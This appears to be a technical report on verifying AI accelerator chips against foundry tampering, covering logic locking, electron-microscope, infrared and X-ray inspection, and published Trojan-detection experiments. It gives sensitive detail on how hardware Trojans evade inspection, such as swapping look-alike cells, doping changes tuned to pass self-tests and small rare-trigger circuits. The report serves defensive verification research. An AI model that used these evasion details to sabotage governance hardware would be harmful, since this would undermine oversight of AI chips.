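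SCONE, presented in 2025, extends SFLL by adding m inputs to a circuit's original n. The intention was to increase the number of combinations an attacker must consider from 2^n to 2^(n+m). Saha, Nabeel and colleagues (2026), in *Security Analysis for SCONE Logic Locking*, showed that it does not. Each added input is an XOR of original inputs, so it carries no new information. In their example, a circuit has inputs x1, x2 and x3, and the lock adds

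e1 = x1 xor x2 and e2 = x2 xor x3.

Five inputs appear to allow 32 combinations, but choosing the first three fixes the other two, which leaves eight.

In one version of SCONE, the chip itself computes the added inputs. An attacker with the netlist can set x1, x2 and x3 to 1 in turn and see which of e1 and e2 change, so n inputs take n tests instead of 2^n. With a more general form of this method, the team recovered the formulas for the added inputs in every circuit it tried, including a small Arm processor. The formulas are not the locking key, but hiding them was supposed to make the lock stronger. Saha and colleagues propose a non-linear replacement that withstood the attacks they tried, but most locks that were later broken had also passed their designers' tests.

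*Implementing Homomorphic Encryption-Based Logic Locking in System-on-Chip Designs* (2026) addresses a different concern, that a leaked key can expose an entire design. It bases the lock on homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer process data without decrypting it.

### What would count as a secure lock?

Several researchers blame the failures on vague goals. Guin and Subramanyan borrow the term "fuzzy security" from the computer scientist Boaz Barak to describe a cycle in which an inventor makes vague claims for a scheme, someone breaks it, and the inventor adjusts it, but nobody states precisely what it is supposed to achieve. Chhotaray and Shrimpton see the lack of formal definitions as the root cause of the repeated breaks. *Logic Locking Connecting Theory and Practice* (2022) adds that the cycle of attacks and improvised defences has held back adoption. The tests are also hard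 to compare. *Benchmarking at the Frontier of Hardware Security* (2020) found that some teams added key gates until the circuit had grown by 5%, while others picked a key length such as 128 bits.

Several definitions of security have been proposed, but *Locked Circuit Indistinguishability* observes that none has won general agreement. Beerel, Georgiou and colleagues (2022), in *Towards a Formal Treatment of Logic Locking*, found that some were impossible to satisfy. One required that, for every circuit, every attacker have only a tiny chance of producing an equivalent circuit. No lock can meet this definition, because an attacker that ignores the locked design and always outputs the same adder will succeed every time that adder is the circuit that was locked.

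Their own definition is a game in which the attacker names two circuits of the same size, the designer locks one of them at random, and the attacker tries to tell which. The lock is secure if the attacker does barely better than chance. This is a much stricter test than whether an attacker can recover the whole design, and it suits sabotage better, since a saboteur may need only one fact about the circuit.

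The one construction that passes is a universal circuit, a programmable structure that can act as any circuit up to a given size. The foundry sees the same gates whatever the design, and the key specifies the design. Sisejkovic and colleagues put its overhead "far beyond acceptable levels". Beerel and colleagues proved that a lock much smaller than a universal circuit can meet their definition only if it relies on a cryptographic assumption, meaning an assumption that some problem is too hard to solve. They knew of no existing scheme that relied on one. Designers can compromise by making only the most sensitive block programmable, but the proof does not automatically cover the commercial programmable logic they would use.

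Rahman and colleagues take a more practical view. They accept that no single lock resists every kind of attack and propose six layers of protection. Separate defences for the memory, the wires and the test circuitry would make an attack harder. But all the layers protect the same key, so an attacker who gets it by any route has defeated them all. The theorists' case seems stronger to that extent, although Beerel and colleagues don't insist on a proof for everything. They note that AES has no security proof, but that a precise goal still helped its designers avoid mistakes.

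### What a secret key does to verification

Logic locking was invented to solve a different problem from the verifier's. Flashbots points out that it assures the chip's designer, but not necessarily its user.

Locking a published governance function would achieve little, because an attacker can run the SAT attack using the published design in place of a working chip. The maker could still lock the unpublished parts of the accelerator. Knechtel and colleagues argue that an attacker who cannot recover the design will have trouble finding the right place for a targeted Trojan. This is plausible, but how much trouble is unclear. Sisejkovic and colleagues note that researchers measure the difficulty of recovering the key rather than of inserting a Trojan. According to *TroLLoc* (2024), none of the earlier locks intended to stop Trojans could conclusively do so. The paper proposes combining locking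 with a layout that leaves less free space for extra gates.

This benefit is uncertain, and locking also gives the verifier a key to worry about. An inspector who compares the chip with the published netlist will find key gates that the netlist does not contain, and will need the key to confirm that the two are equivalent. The loaded key also determines what the circuit does. Suppose A means "the licence is genuine", B means "the licence is in date", C is an emergency override, and the chip runs when Y is 1. With K = 0, the chip requires a valid licence or the override. With K = 1, the same gates let it run without a licence. A dishonest maker could design a lock with two useful keys, one that gives the published behaviour and another that switches it off. Images of the gates would look the same with either key, so the verifier would need to know which key each chip holds and that nobody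 can replace it.

Wrong locking keys can also expose a circuit's secrets. For *Locking-Enabled Security Analysis of Cryptographic Circuits*, researchers at the University of Stuttgart loaded wrong locking keys into encryption circuits. Against small ciphers designed for cheap devices, they recovered the encryption key in 27% to 87% of cases without physically disturbing the chip, and they had some success against full-size AES. The paper concludes that locking makes such circuits less secure. *The Impact of Logic Locking on Confidentiality* (2025) shows how this can happen. The gates added for locking create new paths, and some locking keys open a path from the encryption key to an output. A governance function that signs reports also holds a secret key, and someone able to load locking keys might be able to extract it in a similar way.

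### If the verifier holds the key

If the verifier, instead of the maker, loaded the key, accelerators would arrive locked, and the verifier could inspect a sample before activating the rest. This would also help with counting accelerators, because a foundry that secretly made 10,000 extra could not use them properly without the key, provided that wrong keys cause enough errors.

The arrangement would be fragile, because chips made with the same masks have the same key gates and need the same key. Designers can encrypt the key differently for each chip, but anyone who extracts the decrypted key from one chip has the key to all of them. The buyer would also depend on the verifier, which could withhold the key or load a wrong one, much like the holder of an off-switch in some governance proposals. The key could be split between two rival states by giving each a random-looking number and combining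 the two with XOR to produce the key. Neither state could then activate a chip alone, but both would have to trust the machine that combined the numbers.

Holding the key would not tell the verifier whether the foundry had added anything. Suppose the foundry puts one more XOR gate after the small circuit, so that the chip outputs

Y xor T,

where T is 0 until a hidden counter reaches some enormous value. With the right key, the chip gives the correct output in every test the verifier has time to run. The key gates respond only to the key and to the signals on their own wires, and nothing in them detects extra circuitry elsewhere. Unlocking the chip is therefore just another functional test, with the same blindness to rare triggers.

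Sisejkovic and colleagues think a universal circuit might make it possible to prove that a foundry cannot aim a Trojan at a function it cannot recognise, but that Trojans that work in any design would remain possible. For example, a foundry could add a circuit that cuts the power on a certain date without knowing what the chip computes.

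## Controlled experiments with electron microscopes

Designers use split manufacturing and logic locking to prevent tampering, but a verifier checking whether someone tampered with a chip anyway has to look inside it. The parts of a modern transistor are too small to see with an ordinary light microscope, so inspectors use a scanning electron microscope (SEM), which sweeps a beam of electrons across an exposed surface and builds an image from the electrons that come back.

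Researchers can measure how well electron-microscope inspection works by planting changes in chips and counting how many an inspector finds. The best-documented public test is probably *Red Team vs. Blue Team* (Puschner, Moos and colleagues, 2023), which examined four chips made in 90-, 65-, 40- and 28-nanometre processes. Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips* (2023) lists Germany's Federal Criminal Police Office as a partner.

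### From packaged chip to cell-by-cell comparison

An inspector first has to remove the chip from its package. Most packages are plastic and dissolve in acid, according to *SoK*, a survey of 187 papers on hardware reverse engineering (Karadağ, Klix and colleagues, 2026). A package that holds several dies under one metal lid needs milling instead.

The standard cells sit at the bottom of the chip, beneath all the wiring. Puschner's team reached them from the back by milling away silicon, then etching off more with choline hydroxide until the undersides of the cells were exposed. In the images, the metal plugs, or vias, that connect the transistors to the wiring above show up as bright dots. The insulating trenches between transistors look grey, and the silicon looks dark.

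At the magnification needed to see vias, each microscope image covers only a tiny area. The team therefore took several thousand overlapping images and joined them with stitching software. They then had to line up the result with the layout file. Images taken from the back are mirrored, and in the team's example the picture was also turned by 90 degrees. Small stitching errors had distorted it into a slight trapezoid, which rotating and scaling could not correct, so the team used a perspective transformation to fit it to the rectangular layout.

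Once the two matched, the software cut out a picture of every cell and ran two checks. The first was for added gates. Filler cells pad the gaps between logic cells, and an attacker could replace one with a gate. Logic cells have vias, which appear as bright dots, so the software searched for dots of that size wherever the layout file listed a filler.

The second check looked for swapped gates. For each cell type, the software used the first cell it found as a template and compared every other cell with the same label against it. Where different types looked too similar for this, it compared only the positions of the vias.

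These checks need each cell's name, position and size, but not the shapes inside it. The stripped-down layout file that Benini and colleagues described would come close to providing this. However, comparing a chip's cells with one another would miss a change that the foundry made in the same way to every cell of one type, because those cells would still match.

The procedure destroys the chip, so any conclusion about the rest of a shipment depends on sampling. It also covers only the cell layer. If a saboteur rerouted a wire in a higher layer, as the finishing plant could do in split manufacturing, the procedure would miss it because every cell would still match its position in the layout file.

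### Forty planted changes

Moos had designed the four chips for his doctorate and had them manufactured, so the team owned both the chips and the true layout files. Nobody could add a Trojan to a finished chip, so Moos altered the files instead. For example, relabelling a NAND gate as a filler made the chip appear to contain an extra gate, while relabelling it as a NOR gate made the gate appear to have been swapped. He made ten changes per chip at random positions, 40 among 3.4 million cells in all, and the inspectors did not know where they were.

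| | 90 nm | 65 nm | 40 nm | 28 nm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Area examined | 2.089 mm² | 1.848 mm² | 1.052 mm² | 0.962 mm² |
| Cells | 453,850 | 571,060 | 917,819 | 1,467,851 |
| Added cells found | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| Replaced cells found | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
| False positives, added cells | 0 | 0 | 4 | 17 |
| False positives, replaced cells | 136 | 6 | 11 | 343 |
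| Imaging time | about 34 hours | about 23 hours | about 53 hours | about 36 hours |
| Analysis time | about 2 hours | about 3 hours | about 5 hours | about 4 hours |

(An early slide in the team's presentation gives six added and four replaced cells per chip. The results above have it the other way round, and a later reanalysis of the same images by Dorschel and colleagues also counts six replacements.)

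The inspectors found 37 of the 40 changes. The three they missed were all replaced gates on the 28-nanometre chip, whose manufacturing process is the closest to those used for AI accelerators. An added gate is easier to find because it puts vias where there should be none, while a replaced gate only changes how the vias are arranged.

The samples were small, so the error rates are rough. The team found all 16 added cells, but a method that misses 17% of added cells would still find all 16 about one time in 20. At 28 nanometres, the team found three of six replaced cells, which is compatible with a true miss rate anywhere between about 12% and 88%.

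Dust or debris caused 161 of the 517 false positives across the four chips. Ruhr University Bochum reports that a single speck or hair can hide a whole row of cells on the 28-nanometre chip. An inspector can dismiss many false alarms by looking at the picture, but checking a hidden cell requires preparing another copy of the chip. According to Karadağ and colleagues, perfect results require several samples, partly because a mistake in preparation can't be undone.

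Puschner's team worked without a clean room or a microscope designed for chips, and hoped that both, along with better software, would improve the results. Another possible reason for the misses is that the 28-nanometre cells look more alike, in which case a better microscope would not be enough.

### Cells that look the same

To separate the two explanations, Dorschel and colleagues first removed as much noise as they could. They reduced each cell to the positions of its vias. Because a single picture might miss a via or contain a false bright spot, they lined up 50 pictures of each type of cell and kept only the dots that appeared in most of them. If the software missed a real via in one picture out of five, the chance of missing it in at least half of the 50 would be less than one in 50,000. Any remaining similarity had to come mainly from the design of the cells.

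They then scored how similar two types of cell were:

similarity = vias that coincide ÷ all distinct via positions in the two cells.

One example compares two versions of an OR gate, one with 13 vias and the other with 15. When the software lays one pattern over the other, 12 vias coincide, leaving one unmatched in the first version and three in the second. That makes 16 distinct positions, so the score is 12/16, or 0.75. A score of 1 means that all the vias coincide.

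The team compared only pairs of cells with the same width and different functions. A wider cell would not fit in the gap, and swapping two cells with the same function would achieve nothing. The average score was between 0.35 and 0.37 in the three older processes and 0.5 at 28 nanometres. Most pairs were therefore easy to tell apart in every process, but the most similar pairs matter more to an attacker.

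At 28 nanometres, five pairs scored exactly 1. Four paired an inverter with a buffer, and the fifth paired an XOR gate with an XNOR gate. The team swapped gates of these kinds to disable the privilege check in the Ibex processor. The 90-nanometre library had one pair that scored 1, also an XOR and an XNOR. The 40-nanometre library had one too, a cell that always outputs 1 and a cell that always outputs 0. Designers use such cells for fixed settings, so swapping them might turn on a test mode that the maker meant to disable. The 65-nanometre library had no perfect match, but its most similar pair scored 0.97.

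Puschner's random changes rarely tested this weakness because, by Dorschel and colleagues' counts, the nine types of cell in the five pairs make up only about 9,600 of the 1.47 million cells on the 28-nanometre chip, or less than 1%. An attacker, however, can choose which cells to change. On the 90-nanometre chip, Puschner's team found all six replaced cells, but when Dorschel and colleagues simulated swaps within the ten most similar pairs, the same template matching missed almost all of the swaps.

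Their own software flags a cell if some other type fits it clearly better than its labelled type, whereas Puschner's flagged any cell that fitted its labelled type badly. This makes the newer software less sensitive to dirt, since a stray bright spot usually worsens the fit with every type. It found all 24 replaced cells in the original test, including the three that Puschner's team had missed. This second test was probably not blind, because the images had been public for years and Moos, who planted the changes, co-wrote the newer paper.

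The new method also failed badly on the 65-nanometre chip, where it mistook bright blemishes for vias and produced more than 5,000 false positives for replaced cells, compared with 6 for the old method. It produced fewer false positives than the old method at 90 nanometres (30 instead of 136) and at 28 (91 instead of 343). The paper says the new method reduced false positives on three of the four chips, but the paper's table shows a slight increase at 40 nanometres, from 11 to 16. Dorschel and colleagues recommend using both methods, which makes sense because the two fail for different reasons.

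Neither method can find a swap between cells with identical via patterns. Removing the layers from the front to look at the lowest wiring might distinguish some pairs, but Dorschel and colleagues expect little or no visible difference between the XOR and XNOR gates at 90 nanometres.

### Designing the look-alikes out

The designer can remedy this before the chip is made by telling the design software not to use certain cells. Dorschel and colleagues excluded the nine 28-nanometre types and generated their processor's layout again. The processor's area grew by 0.013%, its timing worsened by 0.047%, and its power use rose by 0.022%.

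An attacker can still take a forbidden cell from the foundry's library, but the chip no longer contains any cell that looks just like it, so the forbidden cell would stand out wherever the attacker put it. The designer needs to analyse each library only once, using either microscope images or the foundry's drawings. A verifier could then confirm without a microscope that no forbidden cell appears, by checking the names in the layout file.

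This remedy makes inspection at 28 nanometres possible but not easy. The next five pairs scored 0.99, and the cells in one of them differ by a single via, so the inspector still needs clean images. Dorschel and colleagues call for foundries to design libraries in which every type of cell has a clearly different pattern. This could solve more of the problem, but it would limit how foundries design their cells.

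The team predicts that cells will look even more alike in finer processes, where designers pack them into more regular patterns. That seems plausible, but the evidence comes from one library at each process size, and the paper mentions another group that found no identical via patterns in a 55-nanometre library. Someone would need to analyse the library of an accelerator made in a 4-nanometre-class process to know whether it has more or fewer such pairs.

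### Changes to doping

A foundry can also sabotage a transistor without altering any of its shapes. Manufacturers add small amounts of other elements, called dopants, to the silicon so that each part of a transistor conducts as intended. In an inverter, one transistor connects the output to the power supply and another connects it to ground. The input normally determines which one conducts, but the wrong dopants can make the first conduct permanently and prevent the second from conducting at all.

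Becker (2013) presented an inverter altered in this way so that its output is always 1. The alteration left the metal layers, the polysilicon that forms the gates, the active areas and the wells around them unchanged. According to the paper's abstract, reproduced in Schneier's *Adding Backdoors at the Chip Level*, Trojans of this kind resist detailed optical inspection and even comparison with a known-good chip. The team designed one for a circuit derived from the random number generator in Intel's Ivy Bridge processors, and another for an encryption circuit.

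The choice of a random number generator is worrying because governance functions that sign reports depend on one for their secret keys. In OpenTitan, that circuit is among the closed parts.

Features described as "resistant to inspection" may still be visible under some microscopes. Dorschel and colleagues cite a 2014 study by Sugawara and others, *Reversing Stealthy Dopant-Level Circuits*, as evidence that electron microscopy can reveal differences in doping. They expect that imaging a whole die at uniformly high quality would be expensive and difficult, and they did not attempt it. Imaging a small block would be more realistic, especially if the inspectors concentrated on the random number generator and the gates that produce the final decisions.

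Dorschel and colleagues left doping attacks out of their study because such attacks often require noticeable departures from normal factory practice or the help of more people. This is a good reason to worry less about doping attacks by a lone employee, who could more easily swap two cells in a file, but it is much less reassuring if the verifier suspects the foundry's management.

### Wiring layers and newer transistors

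Inspecting the wiring takes more work than inspecting the cells. The inspector usually cuts through one copy of the chip first to see how thick each layer is and what it is made of. On another copy, the inspector removes the layers one at a time from the top by polishing, chemical etching or bombardment with ions, and takes a full set of images after each step. The surface has to stay flat throughout. Removing too little material leaves part of the layer to be imaged hidden, and removing too much destroys that layer.

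Software then has to decide which parts of each image are wires, vias or insulation, a step called segmentation. *Overcoming Data Scarcity and Confidentiality in Hardware Assurance via Synthetic Generation* (August 2026) reports that neural networks do this better than older methods, but that accurate segmentation is still a challenge because of noise, varying image quality and the complexity of the structures.

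Karadağ and colleagues add that a program trained on one chip often does badly on another, because materials and image settings differ, and that people will still have to correct the results by hand.

Researchers often score such programs by the share of pixels labelled correctly, which can also be misleading. A few wrong pixels at the edge of a wire are harmless, but the same number between two wires can make them look connected. Karadağ and colleagues recommend a measure that counts only errors that would change the circuit, but few teams have adopted it. The task is somewhat easier for a verifier with the layout file, because the software only has to decide whether each wire matches its drawing.

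Published research also lags well behind the chips that a verifier would want to check. Of the 40 papers in which Karadağ and colleagues could identify the manufacturing process, most dealt with 180 to 28 nanometres. Only four covered FinFETs, the transistors with an upright fin that chipmakers introduced around 2012 and Nvidia's B200 uses. None covered the newest type, in which the gate surrounds the channel on all sides, as in Intel's 18A process. The survey concludes that nobody can properly verify chips from current processes. That fairly describes the published work, but the survey also says that these methods are used mostly in national security and specialised industry. Some of the people working there may be able to do more than they publish.

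Karadağ and colleagues tested all 30 sets of data or software released with the papers in their survey, and could reproduce the main results of only seven papers. Puschner's team released its images, reduced layout files and code, which allowed Dorschel and colleagues to find weaknesses that the original test had missed. The three groups share members, so a test by an unconnected laboratory would be valuable.

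### Leaving no room for a Trojan

Designers can try to make the inspector's job easier by filling the chip so tightly that an attacker has nowhere to add gates. *Trojan Insertion versus Layout Defenses for Modern ICs* (Knechtel, Eslami and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest that tested this idea at 7 nanometres. The contest used a process kit made for universities, and no chips were manufactured. Four teams, of 23 designers in total, spent about 3,240 hours protecting the layouts of six cryptographic circuits. Three attackers spent about 1,080 hours trying to insert 36 Trojans designed to leak secrets, corrupt data or waste power.

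The defenders shrank the chips, moved cells together and filled gaps with extra buffers or locking gates. In the densest layout, cells took up almost 95% of the available positions. Earlier researchers had argued that beyond a certain density there would be no room for a Trojan.

The attackers made room for the Trojans by removing buffers that the circuit did not need and replacing oversized gates with smaller ones. They then added each Trojan with the function that design software provides for late corrections. In its most aggressive mode, this method got every Trojan into every protected layout, but most of the resulting circuits broke the foundry's design rules or were too slow. Of the 108 combinations of Trojan and defence across the layouts of the three best teams, only one was free of violations.

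After the contest, the attackers improved their software and raised that number to 18. The winning team's layouts, which had been the most resistant to the first attack, were the least resistant to the second and accounted for half of the 18. The other 90 still broke design rules, but they averaged 7 to 35 violations per layout, depending on the team, so an attacker might be able to repair many of them by hand. Each automated attempt took only tens of minutes.

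The contest organisers helped the attackers by telling them which storage elements held sensitive data, and the Trojans were not designed to escape factory tests. Even so, a crowded layout does not prove that nobody added anything. Crowding might still help an inspector with a microscope, because the attackers had to remove, shrink or move other cells to fit a Trojan into a full layout, and each change is another difference from the approved layout file. The contest did not test whether inspectors would notice these differences.

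### How long an accelerator would take

Puschner's team needed about 36 hours to image 0.962 square millimetres of the 28-nanometre chip, or about 37 hours per square millimetre. A large accelerator die measures about 800 square millimetres, and a block of governance circuitry might measure 2 square millimetres.

| | Calculation | Time on one microscope |
|---|---|---|
| Whole die, 800 mm² | 800 ÷ 0.962 × 36 hours | about 29,900 hours, or 3.4 years |
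| Governance block, 2 mm² | 2 ÷ 0.962 × 36 hours | about 75 hours, or 3 days |

These estimates assume that the microscope runs day and night at the same settings, that imaging time grows in proportion to area, and that nothing goes wrong in preparation. They cover one pass over the cell layer. Even within the experiment, imaging time ranged from about 12 hours per square millimetre on the 65-nanometre chip to 50 on the 40-nanometre one. At 50 hours per square millimetre, the whole die would take 4.6 years.

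Both figures are optimistic for a current accelerator, because its features are smaller. Features half as wide require twice as many pixels in each direction, or four times as many in total. If each pixel took the same time, imaging the die would take almost 14 years and the block about 12 days. Smaller features are also harder to distinguish from noise. An inspector can reduce noise by averaging repeated images, but halving it takes about four times as many images.

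Forty microscopes could image the 800 square millimetres in about a month at the 28-nanometre speed, and microscopes built for imaging chips may well be faster than the one in the experiment. Karadağ and colleagues put the cost of preparation and imaging equipment in the millions of dollars, which a state could afford for a small number of chips. If the inspectors divided the work by imaging a different region of each of several chips, they would have to assume the chips were identical, and they might miss alterations made to only some of them.

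Computing time is a smaller problem. Dorschel and colleagues needed about 20 hours on a laptop to find the vias in the 28-nanometre images, and many computers can share that work. People would need longer to check the false positives. At the rate in Puschner's test, an 800-square-millimetre die would produce about 300,000 of them, which would take one person more than 800 hours at ten seconds each. The 2-square-millimetre block would produce about 750, which would take around two hours.

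Inspecting a governance block is therefore much more realistic than inspecting a whole accelerator. But three days would cover only the cells inside the block, not the logic that sends it inputs and acts on its outputs. The inspectors would also need at least one more copy of the chip to trace the wiring.

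## Demonstrations of infrared and X-ray imaging on intact chips

An electron microscope shows only the exposed surface of a chip, so an inspector has to take the chip apart to see the rest. Infrared light and X-rays pass through silicon and can image circuits inside the die. Infrared equipment can cost less than $1,000 and works on a chip still soldered to its board, but its images are too coarse to show individual gates on a modern chip. X-rays can show individual transistors, but the sharpest published scan of a chip took 40 hours to cover a piece less than 5 micrometres wide.

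### Photographing a chip through its back

Silicon blocks visible light by absorbing its photons, each of which carries more than the roughly 1.12 electronvolts needed to free an electron. A photon's energy in electronvolts is roughly 1,240 divided by its wavelength in nanometres, so this absorption stops at about 1,240 ÷ 1.12, or 1,107 nanometres. It is already weak at 1,000 nanometres, where enough light passes through a die to form an image.

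Digital cameras have silicon sensors, which stop detecting light near the wavelength where silicon becomes transparent, because the light passes through them instead of being absorbed. Between about 1,000 and 1,100 nanometres, however, a chip is fairly transparent and an ordinary camera still detects some light. Huang (2023), in *Infra-Red, In-Situ (IRIS) Inspection of Silicon*, used this band for a method he named IRIS. It needs a light source near 1,050 nanometres and a standard camera without the filter that normally keeps infrared off the sensor.

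The camera images the back of the die because metal wiring covers the front. In many modern packages the die is mounted face down, so its back is on top. Infrared light enters through the back, reflects off the transistors and the lowest wiring, and comes out again. The chip can stay soldered to its board, but its back must be bare. One of Huang's early pictures clearly shows the circuits inside a chip on an iPhone 6 circuit board.

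Only laboratories with multi-million-dollar budgets could afford the infrared laser-scanning microscopes already used to diagnose faulty chips. In bunniestudios' *A Kinematically Coupled, Nanometer-Resolution Piezo Focus Stage* (2024), Huang recalls that he was trying to build a cheap copy when he came across photographs that Fritzchens Fritz had taken with a Sony camera and an infrared lamp. One shows the AD102, the large Nvidia die in the RTX 4090 graphics card, and its caption lists a 5-nanometre process. The method can therefore produce at least an overview of a chip fairly similar to an AI accelerator.

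Huang later built a machine around a surveillance camera sensor costing a couple of hundred dollars and a focusing stage costing a few hundred more. Each picture covers a patch 0.8 millimetres wide, so a chip of a couple of dozen square millimetres takes a few hundred overlapping pictures. Ordinary panorama software joined them poorly because it relies on distinctive features, and much of a chip is a repeating pattern. Huang wrote his own program and reported in bunniestudios' *Automated Stitching of Chip Images* (2024) that the machine could reliably produce images of whole chips. An 800-square-millimetre accelerator die would take roughly 10,000 pictures. Huang expects the data for even the largest chips to fit in one desktop computer's memory.

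*Open-IRIS* (Becker, 2025), an MIT undergraduate thesis, describes a complete open-source version that costs under $1,000. This Becker is not the one who studied doping. The device resolved details of 3.47 micrometres with a 20x lens. Its motion system could return to a position only to within 6.5 micrometres, so it too would need software to line up its pictures.

### How fine a detail infrared can show

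Light spreads as it passes through a lens, which blurs every point into a small disc. Two points merge into one when they are closer together than

d = 0.61 × λ ÷ NA,

where λ is the wavelength and NA, the numerical aperture, measures how wide a cone of light the lens collects. A typical 10x lens has a numerical aperture of 0.28. At 1,050 nanometres this gives 0.61 × 1.05 ÷ 0.28, or about 2.3 micrometres. Huang's camera records 4.75 pixels per micrometre, so each blurred point covers about 11 pixels in width. A sensor with more pixels would therefore not sharpen the picture.

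The chips that Puschner and colleagues inspected with an electron microscope give a rough idea of gate size. Dividing each chip's area by its number of cells gives the average cell size, including filler cells.

| Process | Average area per cell | Cells in a square 2.3 µm wide |
|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 4.6 µm² | about 1 |
| 65 nm | 3.2 µm² | about 2 |
| 40 nm | 1.1 µm² | about 5 |
| 28 nm | 0.66 µm² | about 8 |

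Infrared can therefore come close to showing single cells at 90 nanometres, and it can tell many of them apart at 130 nanometres, the process used by the best open kits. Advanced chips pack more than 100 million transistors into a square millimetre, according to *X-ray world record*, an article from the Swiss university EPFL. At that density, a square 2.3 micrometres wide would hold at least 530 transistors, enough for about 130 simple gates.

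No lens working in air can have a numerical aperture above 1, which limits the resolution to about 0.64 micrometres. Specialists can resolve finer detail by pressing a small silicon lens against the back of the die, but this is slower and needs a carefully polished surface.

Even in a blurred picture, memories, processor cores and blocks of logic have different textures, so a missing block, an extra memory or a substituted die should stand out. A buyer could photograph every accelerator in a delivery this way and compare each with one that a laboratory had taken apart. The lighting would have to be the same each time, because Huang found that a chip's appearance changes with the angle of the light. He also found Intel's chips harder to photograph, probably because their heavily doped silicon scatters more of the light.

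### Electrical tests for what the camera misses

Huang proposes checking the fine detail electrically, with a scan test. The tester loads a chosen pattern of bits into the chip's storage elements, lets the logic between them run for one clock cycle, and reads out the result. A gate with the wrong function will give a wrong bit for some pattern.

A saboteur could defeat the test by leaving an unaltered copy of the circuit on the chip to produce the test results, while an altered copy handles normal operation. But the second copy would take up space, and Huang argues that an infrared image can rule out that much extra circuitry.

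The argument holds fairly well for a change that takes up no extra space. An infrared image would not show the gate swaps in the Ibex processor, but a scan test should detect them.

A Trojan with a rare trigger is harder to detect, because it can pass the test without a second copy of anything. It can recognise one particular 64-bit value with 21 gates: 16 that each check four bits, four that combine those results, and one that combines the last four. The scan patterns almost certainly won't contain that value. At the average cell size on Puschner's 28-nanometre chip, the 21 gates would cover about 14 square micrometres, less than three of the 2.3-micrometre squares in the table. On a chip with 100 million transistors per square millimetre, they would fit in less than half of one square. The layout contest also showed that attackers can free some space even on a crowded chip.

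In April 2024 Huang still had to train software to recognise cells and count the gates in each region. He also hoped to work out strict limits on how much logic a Trojan needs to pass a scan test undetected. Design software could then build a scan chain suited to infrared inspection into a chip, with enough test coverage that any Trojan able to evade the test would be large enough to see. Until someone works out those limits, the combination of scan testing and infrared imaging is plausible but unproven, and the 21-gate example suggests that the limits would be uncomfortably small for a modern chip.

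Changes to doping are even harder to catch with this approach. They take up no space, and Huang accepts that his camera cannot detect them, so only the electrical test could find them. Becker's 2013 Trojan in a random number generator was designed to pass the generator's self-test, which feeds in fixed data and compares a 32-bit checksum of the output with the expected value. An attacker can simulate different constant values for the sabotaged bits until one produces the right checksum, which takes about 4 billion attempts on average. A scan test that reads every storage element would be much harder to evade, but designers often leave scan chains out of blocks that hold secret keys because a thief could use the chains to read the keys.

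Inspectors can also take an electrical fingerprint of a chip by measuring how much power it uses or how quickly signals travel through it. Extra gates draw some current even when idle, and they delay any signal that passes through them. Inspectors could measure a batch of chips, take a few apart to examine under an electron microscope, and use the earlier measurements of those found to be clean as a standard for the rest.

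Unmodified chips from one factory differ by several percent in speed and often by more in idle current. The 21 gates would be about 0.0014% of the cells on the 28-nanometre chip, far too few to notice in its total power use. Timing is more sensitive because the tester can measure one path at a time. Adding one gate to a path of 20 similar gates would slow it by about 5%, which an inspector might detect by comparing it with neighbouring paths on the same chip. Swapping two gates of similar speed would barely change the timing.

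### How X-ray ptychography works

X-rays have wavelengths far smaller than a transistor, so diffraction blurs X-ray images much less than infrared ones. But nobody can make X-ray lenses good enough to form sharp images at that scale, so ptychography computes the image instead of forming it with a lens.

The beam has to be coherent, meaning that its waves are in step, like those of a laser. It lights up a small spot on the chip, and the metal and silicon there scatter the waves. The waves then interfere with one another and make a pattern of light and dark on a detector several metres away. The stage moves the chip by less than the width of the spot, the detector records another pattern, and so on across the sample. Each pattern is

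I(s) = |F[P(x − s) × O(x)]|²,

where s is the position of the beam, P describes the beam, and O describes how the chip changes it at each point x. F is the Fourier transform, which converts the wave leaving the chip into the wave that reaches the detector.

The detector records how bright the wave is but not its phase, meaning where it is in its cycle, so many different structures could produce the same pattern. The overlap between spots solves this problem because the same piece of chip affects several patterns, and the software searches for the structure that best fits all of them. Repeating this from many angles gives a three-dimensional image, as in a hospital CT scan.

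Coherent X-rays this strong come from synchrotrons, large ring-shaped accelerators in which magnets bend a beam of fast electrons, making it emit X-rays. Levi and Aeppli (2022), in *The Naked Chip*, describe the first chip experiments at the Swiss Light Source, a synchrotron at the Paul Scherrer Institute. Their team bought an Intel Pentium processor, made in a 22-nanometre process, for about $50 and cut out a cylinder 10 micrometres wide. The 2017 paper, *High-resolution non-destructive three-dimensional imaging of integrated circuits*, reported a resolution of 14.6 nanometres on chips of both known and unknown design. The result on unknown designs matters to a verifier who lacks the layout file, because the imaging does not require one.

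### From a pillar to a flat chip

Cutting out a pillar destroys the chip around it. The method doesn't work on a whole chip, because these X-rays penetrate only about 30 micrometres and can't cross a chip several millimetres wide from edge to edge. In 2019 the team solved this problem with a technique called laminography. They tilted the chip and rotated it about an axis perpendicular to its surface, so that the beam always took a short path through it.

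*Three-dimensional imaging of integrated circuits with macro- to nanoscale zoom* (Holler, Odstrcil and colleagues, 2019) reports scans of a chip 2.5 millimetres square, made in a 16-nanometre process. According to the supplementary information, the team polished the silicon on the back of the chip down to 20 micrometres. A coarse scan covered a square 300 micrometres wide at 500-nanometre resolution in 30 hours. A fine scan covered a circle 40 micrometres wide at 19-nanometre resolution in 60 hours. The fine scan used 2,872 views of the chip, each built from 485 diffraction patterns, or about 1.4 million patterns in total. The tilted chip never turned fully edge-on, so some viewing angles are missing and the image is less sharp vertically than horizontally.

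In *Chip Scan*, Holler, Odstrcil and colleagues (2020) then tested whether the image could reveal a mismatch with the design. They replaced a small part of the lowest wiring layer in the layout file with a false pattern, and their software found the discrepancy. It could also detect places where wiring was missing. In another part of the layer, they confirmed that the wires in the image connected the same points as in the layout file.

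This shows that the comparison can work, but not how often it fails, because *Chip Scan* reports no error rates like those from Puschner's test. A patch of false wiring is also easier to notice than one gate replaced with a nearly identical one.

Sharper X-ray images could eventually resolve the cases that the electron microscope could not. An XOR gate and an XNOR gate may have identical vias, but their transistors or the connections between them must differ somewhere, and X-rays show both in three dimensions. Holler and colleagues say the same instrument could also detect dopants through X-ray fluorescence, in which atoms give off X-rays characteristic of their element. This might expose a doping Trojan, but the paper does not demonstrate it.

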